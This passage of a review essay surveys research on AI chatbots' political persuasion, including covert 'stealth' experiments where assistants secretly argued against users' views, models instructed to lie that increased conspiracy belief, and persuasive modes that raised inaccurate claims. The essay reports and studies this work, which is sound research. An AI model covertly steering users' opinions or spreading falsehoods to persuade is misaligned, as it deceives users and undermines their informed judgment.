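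The case that instructions matter still holds. All the models in the comparison became persuasive when told to, and they increased support more than a campaign video did. On immigration, the average increase was 20 percentage points for the models and 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, it was 13.6 points for the models and about 6 for the video, though the researchers took the video figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for comparison. The conversations took longer than the videos, which accounts for some of the difference. The models almost always argued the side they were assigned. Out of thousands of conversations, the researchers found one in which a model, Claude, declined and discussed both sides instead.

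### Errors that come with the facts

More claims mean more chances to be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall when persuasion rose:

- With the instruction to use facts, the accurate share of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%.
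- GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment, and from 82% to 72% in another.
- The judge that made Llama models more persuasive lowered their accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Those conversations also contained four times as many claims, so a person would have seen roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

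False claims don't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive either, after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Someone who steers a chatbot only to win an argument may therefore spread false claims without intending to.

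People can also steer models towards falsehood on purpose. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss with AI models a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, depending on their instructions. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for them. These results are encouraging about safeguards, but they also support the steering view, because whoever writes the instructions can leave out the accuracy instruction.

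### Voters in three countries

Many people are undecided about policies such as a new minimum wage, but most voters already have firm opinions of presidential candidates and are harder to persuade about them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' minds about candidates before the American election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of them. Its instructions were to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

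The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported their candidate and had a larger effect on opponents. According to the published referees' reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of the study, the American shifts were 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Cornell University, where Rand works, reported larger shifts of about 10 points among voters in Canada and Poland who had opposed the chatbot's candidate.

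The American effect is much smaller than the 9.4 points in the British experiments, as we would expect with candidates as famous as Trump and Harris. The referees doubted that the effect would matter much in an election. One of them pointed out that a voter who goes from 100 to 98 has changed very little, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. But the researchers found that the chatbots' effects were larger than those of traditional video advertisements.

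In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told the chatbots on both sides to stick to facts. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". So steering doesn't completely override what a model has learned. An operator can choose which candidate the chatbot supports, but the material it draws on may be less reliable for one side. The inaccuracy may not have reduced support for the right-wing candidates, since one referee noted that accuracy wasn't correlated with persuasive success.

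### Advice that crosses party lines

In most of these experiments, the chatbot argued openly for a position. Fisher and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary use with their secretly liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5. In the first of their two tasks, participants learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage, and the Lacey Act of 1900. They used the chatbot much like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion.

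People's opinions still shifted against their own party's leanings. On topics that conservatives tend to favour, the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift among Democrats by about 2.7, compared with the control model. The liberal chatbot cut those odds by more than half among Republicans. On liberal topics, the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a conservative shift by about four in both parties. Each chatbot had only about 50 users from each party, so these figures are imprecise. The 2.7 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.4.

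In the second task, participants acted as mayors and divided leftover city funds among four services. They submitted a plan, got the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and submitted a final plan. The largest changes came from people whose chatbot leaned against their party:

| Change in share of the funds (percentage points) | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
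|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Four of these eight changes differed significantly from those in the control group, and two more came close. The budget was imaginary, and almost half of participants asked the chatbot what it thought, so some of them may just have been following its advice. But people do ask chatbots for advice, and steered advice can shape a decision even if it doesn't change any deeper belief.

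Fisher and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations, such as appeals to authority and repetition. They found no significant difference between the two biased chatbots and the neutral one, though the result was close to significance (p = 0.07). The framing clearly differed, however. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one about an equitable society and vulnerable residents. The researchers didn't test whether the framing caused the shifts, but the result suggests that a filter for manipulative rhetoric would miss this kind of steering.

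### Signatures as well as opinions

People can give an opinion on a survey without having to act on it, so surveys may be a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and facial recognition. Signing required a name, an email address and agreement to receive updates from the campaign. The researchers told AI models to persuade people to sign without revealing that purpose. People who talked with a persuasive model were more likely to sign than those who had a neutral conversation, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. They were also more willing to direct money to the organisation behind the petition.

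The versions that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, the facts-and-evidence strategy was among the best at changing opinions, but it had the smallest effect on signing of the eight strategies, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies had the largest, at 23.7. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was close to zero in both experiments, but one had only 15 conditions and the other only 8. With 8 conditions, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

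Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. A steerer can therefore benefit from a chatbot without changing anyone's mind, by getting sympathisers to act. Experiments that measure only opinions would not detect this. The finding is limited because the participants were paid for their time, and signing a petition takes much less effort than voting or going to a demonstration.

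### The reply from the unnoticed-drift view

People who worry about unnoticed drift can accept nearly all of these results. They reply that a default slant can arise without anyone intending it, and that it reaches everyone who asks. Nobody has to write a biased instruction, so there is no edit for an investigator to find. xAI could undo the change to Grok's prompt, but deleting a line won't remove a slant that a model has absorbed from millions of documents.

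Their reply is strongest on audience size. Researchers paid people in the experiments to spend several minutes discussing politics with a machine, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would do so voluntarily. Suppose an everyday chatbot moves each of 20 million users by half a point on some issue, and a campaign's chatbot moves 200,000 people by 9 points each. The total movement is 10 million points for the everyday chatbot and 1.8 million for the campaign's. Rival campaigns can also cancel each other out, as Harris and Trump chatbots might. Default slants are less likely to cancel out if most models lean the same way, as they did in Potter and colleagues' simulated elections.

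However, the half-point figure in this example is invented, and the argument depends on it. If ordinary answers have no effect, the total is still zero across 20 million users. Someone trying to steer opinion may not need a separate campaign chatbot either. The owner of a popular assistant already has the 20 million users and could slant its ordinary answers instead of starting debates, much as Shu and colleagues slanted GPT-4o's history summaries. An experiment that slipped undisclosed arguments into people's everyday chatbot conversations gives a better idea of how well this works outside a survey.

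Deliberate steering is also harder to detect than slant from training text. Outsiders can test a model's default answers repeatedly, and a stable lean will eventually show up. But an operator can turn steering on for one topic in the week before an election and turn it off before anyone tests for it.

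## The view that chatbots move people towards evidence and expert opinion

The philosopher Dan Williams expects chatbots' influence to do more good than harm, whereas people who worry about unnoticed drift or deliberate steering treat it as a danger. In "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", published in his newsletter Conspicuous Cognition in March 2026, he calls language models a "technocratising force", meaning that they shift influence over opinion back towards experts. If he is right, someone who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot will usually end up with a better-supported belief.

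### Why AI companies might favour experts

Williams starts with social media, which let people bypass the editors and broadcasters who used to decide which views reached a large audience. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper quotes Williams's view that this helped populists mainly "by exposing voters to widespread non-elite perspectives", and much less by fooling people with fake news. Williams says that in Western democracies those perspectives include xenophobia, conspiracy theories and quack science.

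AI companies have different incentives. They hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone. A chatbot that gave partisan or false answers would be a poor product and could bring lawsuits and bad publicity. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, in which experts would gather facts and explain them to citizens and policymakers. Williams also builds on Dylan Matthews, who calls language models "epistemically converging" because they bring people's pictures of reality closer together.

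The argument from incentives works best for errors that somebody will notice. A user who gets a wrong drug dose may complain or sue, but hardly anyone will sue over an answer that gives four sentences to a warehouse fire and half a sentence to the deaths. Companies also want users to come back, which gives them a reason to flatter users as well as inform them. Grok's "white genocide" replies fit the argument only partly. The threat of bad publicity did not prevent them, but xAI responded within a day.

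Roper doubts that the owners of AI companies will serve the public better than newspaper owners did, and thinks they have less interest in "speaking truth to power". The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) disputes Williams's view of social media, citing evidence that social media exposes people to more viewpoints and that newspapers and television have done more to polarise politics. If so, a move from social media to chatbots might reduce polarisation less than Williams expects.

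### Where the chatbots' answers point

In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tested the idea in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He had already compared the opinions of people who post on social media with those of the wider public, and found that the radical left and right were over-represented among the posters. He then used the same data to test how popular chatbots steer conversations about politics. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the data were tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans.

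All the chatbots nudged people away from extreme positions. Grok pushed most people to the right, but moved hardline conservatives towards the centre. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pushed most people slightly to the left, but moved people on the far left towards the centre. These patterns remained after Burn-Murdoch accounted for which chatbots each party's supporters use, and for chatbots' tendency to agree with the user. The chatbots also almost never endorsed claims that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism. These claims are more common among people who post on social media than in the population as a whole.

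Some of the moderation follows from arithmetic. Suppose opinions run from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right) and a chatbot always answers from −2. It pulls a user at 8 to the left and a user at −8 to the right, so it moderates both, whether or not any expert would choose −2. It is more informative that chatbots take moderate positions at all, and that they still do so when they have information about the user's politics. This is compatible with the audit in which conservative cues moved models' survey answers far to the right, because a chatbot that shifts from −2 to 4 for a conservative user at 8 still pulls that user towards the centre.

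The same arithmetic shows why reducing polarisation also shifts opinion. Suppose the public averages 0, with an SD of 5, and everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the chatbot's −2. The SD falls to 4.5, so people are closer together, but the average moves slightly left, to −0.2. A supporter of Williams may think the reduced polarisation is worth the shift, but people to the right of −2 have moved left only because that was the chatbot's position.

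Burn-Murdoch's test took about a week and relied on existing survey answers, so it can show which way chatbots pull people's opinions but not how far anyone's opinion moved. Its findings also may not apply to other AI products. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, studied the summaries that Google places above its search results. The software assembles these summaries from web pages, so a model that would reject a conspiracy theory in conversation may still repeat one it finds on those pages.

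### Conversations with conspiracy believers

Conspiracy theories are a hard test, since many psychologists thought believers would resist any amount of evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and give their reasons. An AI model condensed each account into one statement, and the person rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some participants then had a three-round conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo responded with evidence to the reasons they had given. The control group talked with it about something unrelated. Everyone then rated the statement again.

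The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average. Someone who started at 80 and changed by that much would finish at 64, less sure but still inclined to believe. The standardised effects in the two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 SD, several times the 0.14 SD for GPT-4o's default history summaries. Believers' ratings probably varied less than the public's would, which inflates the effects from the two experiments. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reported that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and the other 0.8% misleading.

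The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and the effect was still present. But in the British policy experiments, more than half of the effect had disappeared after one month. Perhaps people can decide permanently whether something happened, while news and argument keep pushing their opinions about policy in both directions.

In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which said that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Their corrected data, released in September 2026, include 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*,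 the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. His support is valuable because the original team ran many of the other trials.

### What changed the believers' minds

The conversations might have worked for reasons that have little to do with evidence. People may defer to a machine that they think is neutral, or enjoy a polite conversation with something that does not judge them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 American adults by changing one feature at a time. Belief still fell by a similar amount when they:

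- told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds
- presented the conversation as a debate
- told the model to inform people rather than persuade them
- cut the length of the replies by about half
- replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person.

The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, though it still said that the theory was false. The model's verdict alone was therefore a poor substitute for the facts. However, "a similar amount" is a loose standard. The researchers chose the sample size for the first experiment to give an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a loss of a quarter.

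The version in which the model was told to inform people is the most relevant to everyday chatbots, and its results support Williams's view. It still targeted people's beliefs more directly than ordinary use does, because the model was instructed to supply counterarguments to a belief the person had just stated.

These results seem to conflict with the policy experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which a prompt to use facts gave no general advantage, but the studies made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared a model told to concentrate on facts with one that was free to use them, whereas *Just the Facts* compared a model that could use facts with one that could not. Adding more facts may make little difference even if having some is essential. Conspiracy theories are also mainly claims about what happened, which evidence can contradict directly.

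Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, applied the method to 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The conversations reduced their confidence in those claims more than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claims were wrong. Arguments tailored to people's values worked about as well as those tailored to their information. The strongest deniers changed most, although people who give extreme ratings tend to give more moderate ones the second time anyway. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports another trial, supported by ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism. Fact-based conversations in that trial produced a lasting reduction in such beliefs and made people view Jews more favourably.

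These researchers all chose a false belief and had the model argue against it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, who let models lie when arguing for or against a conspiracy theory, found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants whom the model argued into a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those it argued out of one. Debunking did produce more of the large changes in belief. It also strongly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, whereas promoting a conspiracy theory barely affected them. A later correction could also undo the increase in conspiracy belief. People therefore do not reliably distinguish true arguments from false ones during a conversation, and whether they end up better informed depends heavily on what the model tells them.

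### Voters who look things up

Most people who ask a chatbot about immigration have not just announced a conspiracy theory. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, studied this more ordinary kind of use for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. They surveyed 2,499 adults around the time of the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used one to find information relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. (Dividing one figure by the other suggests that about four in ten eligible voters used chatbots for anything.)

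The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people, who rated their agreement with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines on a seven-point scale. Each person used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of the topics, chosen at random, and then rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost the same amount with chatbots as with search engines. This held for every topic, and even when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* notes that the trials covered one country, a handful of models and short sessions.

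This is good evidence against the fear that chatbots misinform voters. It supports Williams's larger claim less directly. If people use chatbots in place of search engines, then based on these results, public knowledge should not change. Any improvement would have to come from people who would otherwise have relied on social media or looked nothing up. The trials offer some evidence of improvement over looking nothing up, since people's knowledge improved more on the topics they researched than on the others. But the trials had no social media group.

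People can also become better informed while taking on a slanted opinion, as readers of GPT-4o's history summaries may have done. A test of true and false claims would detect the gain in knowledge but not the change in opinion.

### Five hundred contested events

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models side with mainstream scholarship when nobody asks them to take a side. It covers 500 historical events from 45 countries and regions, each with a mainstream scholarly account and a distorted one that a government or political movement had promoted. For example, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Urals in 1957 and contaminated nearby villages, but Soviet officials kept quiet or spoke of a small industrial accident.

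The researchers asked five medium-sized models to write about each event in 11 formats, including a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. Three AI judges decided, by majority vote, whether each response was closer to the mainstream account. The table gives the percentage of responses that failed this test.

| Model | Neutral request | Request for the distorted account |
|---|---|---|
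| Grok-3-mini | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 21.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 96.9 |

When requests were neutral, every model sided with the mainstream account most of the time. Outright endorsement of the distorted account was very rare, making up at most 4.2% of failures, or about 1.3% of all responses from the worst model. The most common failure for most models was softening or leaving out the worst facts, for example by describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". Grok-3-mini more often treated the two accounts as equally valid.

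The failure rates are probably somewhat higher than the true rate of distortion, because they include some responses that admitted the main facts but hedged, and some that presented both sides because the task was to write debate arguments. But no historians helped write the reference accounts, which are based mainly on English-language or Western scholarship. A low failure rate therefore means that the responses mostly agree with that scholarship, as Williams would predict, and is evidence of accuracy only where the scholarship is sound.

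The right-hand column gives his view less support. A user who wants the government's version of a massacre can nearly always get it from these models by asking. The models steer people towards expert opinion by default, but both users and operators can override this.

### Facts, values and whose mainstream

Experts can estimate how many jobs a $15 minimum wage would eliminate, but their expertise can't determine how many lost jobs are acceptable in exchange for higher pay. Burn-Murdoch's own results suggest that chatbots go beyond what expertise can settle. Grok pulls most people to the right and GPT pulls most to the left, so they cannot both be following the same expert consensus on the same questions. Something else, perhaps post-training, must explain at least part of the difference.

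Supporters can reply that the chatbots largely agree where the facts are clear, as on vaccines and autism, and that many disputes about values rest partly on facts. Someone who opposes immigration because they overestimate crime by immigrants may change their mind when they learn the true figure, without changing their values. This reply is fair, but it supports a narrower claim than the claim that chatbots move people towards expert opinion in general. Experts also have political views. Williams himself describes the outlook of the liberal establishment as "technocratic progressivism", so he can hardly regard a move towards it as politically neutral.

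Favouring expert consensus also has a drawback when the experts are wrong. A commenter on Language Log observed that chatbots will give minority views on climate change, but only if users ask for them. That default seems right for climate science, but it would slow the spread of the better view on a question where a minority of researchers later proves correct. Newspapers and textbooks have the same weakness, though readers can choose among several with different editors.

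Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, is less worried. He points out that models persuade by the same means as people do, with evidence and argument, and that books full of lies have existed for centuries without ending human reason. He adds that people would learn to distrust models if they became unreliable. That correction works for false claims that users eventually discover, but it works less well for a softened account of a famine, which may never contradict anything else the reader comes across.

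The effect of a pull towards mainstream views also depends on who produces them. Where a state controls the press, much of the available text in that country's language may repeat the state's position, and a model that learned the majority view would learn propaganda. DeepSeek's moderate answers to American survey questions provide little evidence about this, because China's government has less reason to control what is written about American tax policy than about its own past.

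Williams's supporters can answer that models learn from many countries' writing, so outside scholarship can outweigh a censored press. The history benchmark offers some support for this. Models failed on only 12.2% of neutral requests about Russia and 11.4% of those about Germany, two countries whose worst crimes historians have documented at length. Ortu and colleagues suspect that models do worse where little documentation exists in English. They have not yet extended the benchmark to many languages, so it doesn't show what a Russian speaker would read about Kyshtym.

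## The view that ordinary use changes few opinions

Some political scientists doubt that chatbots change many opinions outside experiments. They accept that a chatbot can persuade someone who sits down to argue with it, but they think few people do that. Their view challenges both the hope that chatbots spread expert opinion and the fear that they spread slant, since both assume that chatbots change minds.

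### Receiving a message and accepting it

Researchers often divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. People have to receive a message, meaning that they come across it and take it in, and then they have to accept it. The average change in a population is the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the average change among those who do. If a conversation moves opinions by an average of 9 points on a 100-point scale, but only one person in a hundred has it, the population average moves 0.09 points.

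Most persuasion experiments pay people to have the conversation, so nearly all of them take part, and the experiments measure only how much their opinions change. Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. He thinks it is harder to get people's attention, and harder still to shift a view they already hold. He cites an estimate that a campaign using chatbots would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Running a model for ten minutes costs very little, so most of that money presumably goes on reaching people.

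People who raise politics with a chatbot probably follow it closely, and people who follow politics closely tend to have firm opinions. Those with weaker opinions would be easier to persuade but are less likely to ask. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon adds that people discount messages from sources they distrust, and expects them to treat chatbots the same way. He worries more that governments and news media will lose public trust by using AI carelessly. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly forecasts that even with widespread AI use, most people will go on reading little political news, and lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce.

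### Eight weeks with a covert advocate

Joshua Kalla, who co-wrote the comparison in which all seven leading models persuaded people, then helped test what happens when people choose their own topics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters by email, about three quarters of them in California. Participants who already used a chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences.

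For four weeks the researchers paid people to get used to the assistant through tasks such as planning trips and looking up economic data. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks, and paid them for each week in which they held at least ten conversations:

- The stealth group, with 1,422 people, used an assistant with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the government to everyone.
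- The control group, with 1,106 people, used the assistant without that instruction.
- The overt group, with 632 people, also used the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

Stealth persuasion means slipping undisclosed arguments of this kind into conversations about other things. When a conversation touched on jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, the assistant was to explain UBI in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted.

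Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) to give the chatbot a good chance of changing opinions. Politicians seldom discuss UBI, so few Americans have settled opinions about it, and it connects easily to everyday questions about money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to jobs lost to AI.

In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI. The table shows how far each treatment moved people towards the side the chatbot argued for.

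| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised effect | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Change on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The stealth effect barely passed the researchers' preregistered significance test. Its interval suggests the effect is unlikely to be larger than 0.07 SD, half the estimated effect of GPT-4o's default history summaries. In seven weekly surveys during the experiment, the researchers detected no effect and saw no clear sign that one was building.

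The tenfold gap between the two treatments probably exaggerates the lasting difference, because participants answered the questions straight after the overt conversation. In the British policy experiments, about 40% of such a shift remained a month later. If the same applied here, the overt effect would shrink from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD, or four times the stealth effect. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey after four weeks but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, and the size of the overt effect after a month is therefore unknown.

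### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The researchers expected almost everyone in the stealth group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups a list of suggested questions about money and added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest. By the end of the eight weeks, 60% of the stealth group had come across UBI. On average, people in that group had about 65 conversations over the eight weeks, and UBI came up in two of them.

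The arguments may have worked well on the people they reached, while everyone else diluted the average. Comparing people who encountered UBI with people who did not wouldn't settle this, since the two groups may have differed from the start. The secret instruction had raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points, so Velez and colleagues used the standard method of dividing the average effect on the whole stealth group, 0.034 SD, by 0.51. With unrounded figures, the result is 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. This method assumes that the instruction could change opinions only through those conversations, which seems reasonable here.

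Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the weak effect on the people reached accounts for a factor of about five. The subject came up for more than half the stealth group, but those people's opinions hardly changed. This counts against the simplest version of the view, which is that chatbots would be persuasive if the subject came up more often.

In a separate experiment, the same models had a larger effect when they argued openly about UBI. DeepSeek shifted people's opinions by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD. An aside in a conversation about something else is a much weaker argument. The sentences naming UBI came to 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Repetition may not make up the difference. People who encountered UBI did so in three or four conversations on average, which adds up to very roughly 200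 words, but the effect was only a fifth of that from the overt conversation.

Fading could explain part of this, since those words were spread over many weeks. About a quarter of participants had a conversation that gave the chatbot an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect on people who heard the argument was 0.14 SD, twice the overall estimate. When the researchers widened the window to a week, it fell to 0.087 SD. They looked for this pattern only after seeing the main result, and people who discuss money on a given day may be unusual, so the evidence is only suggestive.

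More exposure did not lead to larger changes in opinion either. Using each person's conversations from the first four weeks, the researchers predicted how many openings the chatbot would get to make its arguments. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings heard 1.87 arguments on average, and the third with the fewest heard 0.78. Opinions in both thirds moved by about the same amount. Both averages are low, though, so the experiment can't show what hearing 20 or 50 arguments would do.

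The stealth group was slightly more suspicious of the assistant than the control group, rating it 0.12 SD more biased and 0.13 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences are small, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and people did not use or trust the assistant significantly less. Participants had consented to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users. Still, a company that slanted its assistant more strongly to get a larger effect would presumably lose more goodwill and make the slant easier for outsiders to spot.

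### When people ask about the subject itself

This is strong evidence about one kind of steering, in which the chatbot adds two sentences about UBI to the end of an answer about something else, such as a mortgage. Latent bias works differently, because someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about UBI gets a full answer on the subject, along with any slant it contains.

The slant in the experiment also came from a prompt and covered only one issue, while latent bias could affect answers on hundreds of issues. The prompt slanted the chatbot against each person's existing opinion, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. A model's own slant would push both groups the same way, and might strengthen the opinions of people who already agreed with it.

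A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer. During the first four weeks, they randomly assigned 4,423 participants to one of two versions of the assistant and paid them to discuss social media with it. They instructed one version to give a balanced account of social media and mental health, and the other to argue for the benefits, not volunteer any harms, and never reveal that it was taking a side.

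People who used the one-sided version were 0.168 standard deviations (SD) more favourable to social media afterwards. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, and in surveys over the following weeks it was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD. By nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant. The researchers did not preregister this test, but the first effect is too large to be due to chance.

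A one-sided answer can therefore shift opinions without an open debate, at least for a few weeks, when the conversation is about the subject itself. The initial effect is close to the 0.14 SD that Shu and colleagues found for GPT-4o's default history summaries. Latent bias would probably have a smaller effect, because few default answers leave out one side so thoroughly. Participants were also paid to talk about social media, so the result doesn't show how many people would raise the subject themselves.

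### How often people ask

Company records give some idea of how often people discuss politics with chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week in September, and gives these shares for American users of its chatbot Claude:

- Politics, public policy or social issues came up in 5.75% of conversations.
- Elections or voting came up in 0.51%.
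- Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or one conversation in 10,000.

The broad category includes academic research and questions about government services, so many of those conversations may have had nothing to do with anyone's political opinions. With a narrower definition, *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* puts politics at about half a percent of American conversations in April and May 2026, ranking it next to home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

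Surveys of people give much larger numbers. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) polled 2,140 Americans in late September and found that 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, based on a March survey of 1,000 adults, found that 23% use chatbots to learn more about a current issue, while about 56% never use them to inform themselves about politics.

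The poll's 21% and Anthropic's 0.51% are compatible because the first is a share of people and the second a share of conversations. If everyone had ten conversations a week, each with a 0.51% chance of concerning an election, about a third of people would have at least one about an election within eight weeks. The real share is probably lower, since a few enthusiasts may account for many of the political conversations, and the poll also counted people who only planned to ask. Both kinds of evidence suggest that a sizeable minority of people consult chatbots about elections, though only rarely.

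The voters who are easiest to persuade are also less likely to ask a chatbot. According to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 9% of voters who were undecided between the parties expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of people voting for Democrats and 17% of people voting for Republicans.

The view is less convincing for small local contests. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that politics accounted for about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day, and elections or voting for more than 5%. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding when it came to judicial races and ballot measures. A voter who asks for guidance on two unfamiliar candidates for judge is likely to receive the message and, with no opinion to defend, to accept it. If slanted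 answers change votes at all, they probably do so in these contests, where a few hundred votes may decide the result.

### Looking for effects in the 2026 elections

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that chatbots were changing many votes in the American midterms and found none. He accepts that the models are persuasive in experiments, and describes a British study in which they moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But when one campaign sent voters text messages from a chatbot, only 1.7% replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters contacted.

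Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because seeing an advertisement is different from talking with a chatbot, and polls can miss by four points for many reasons. The results count against large effects, but an effect of a few tenths of a point would not be detectable in such data. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that AI's advantage probably does not carry over outside the lab, but warns that researchers understand AI persuasion much less well than AI's abilities in hacking or mathematics.

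### Whether small shifts add up

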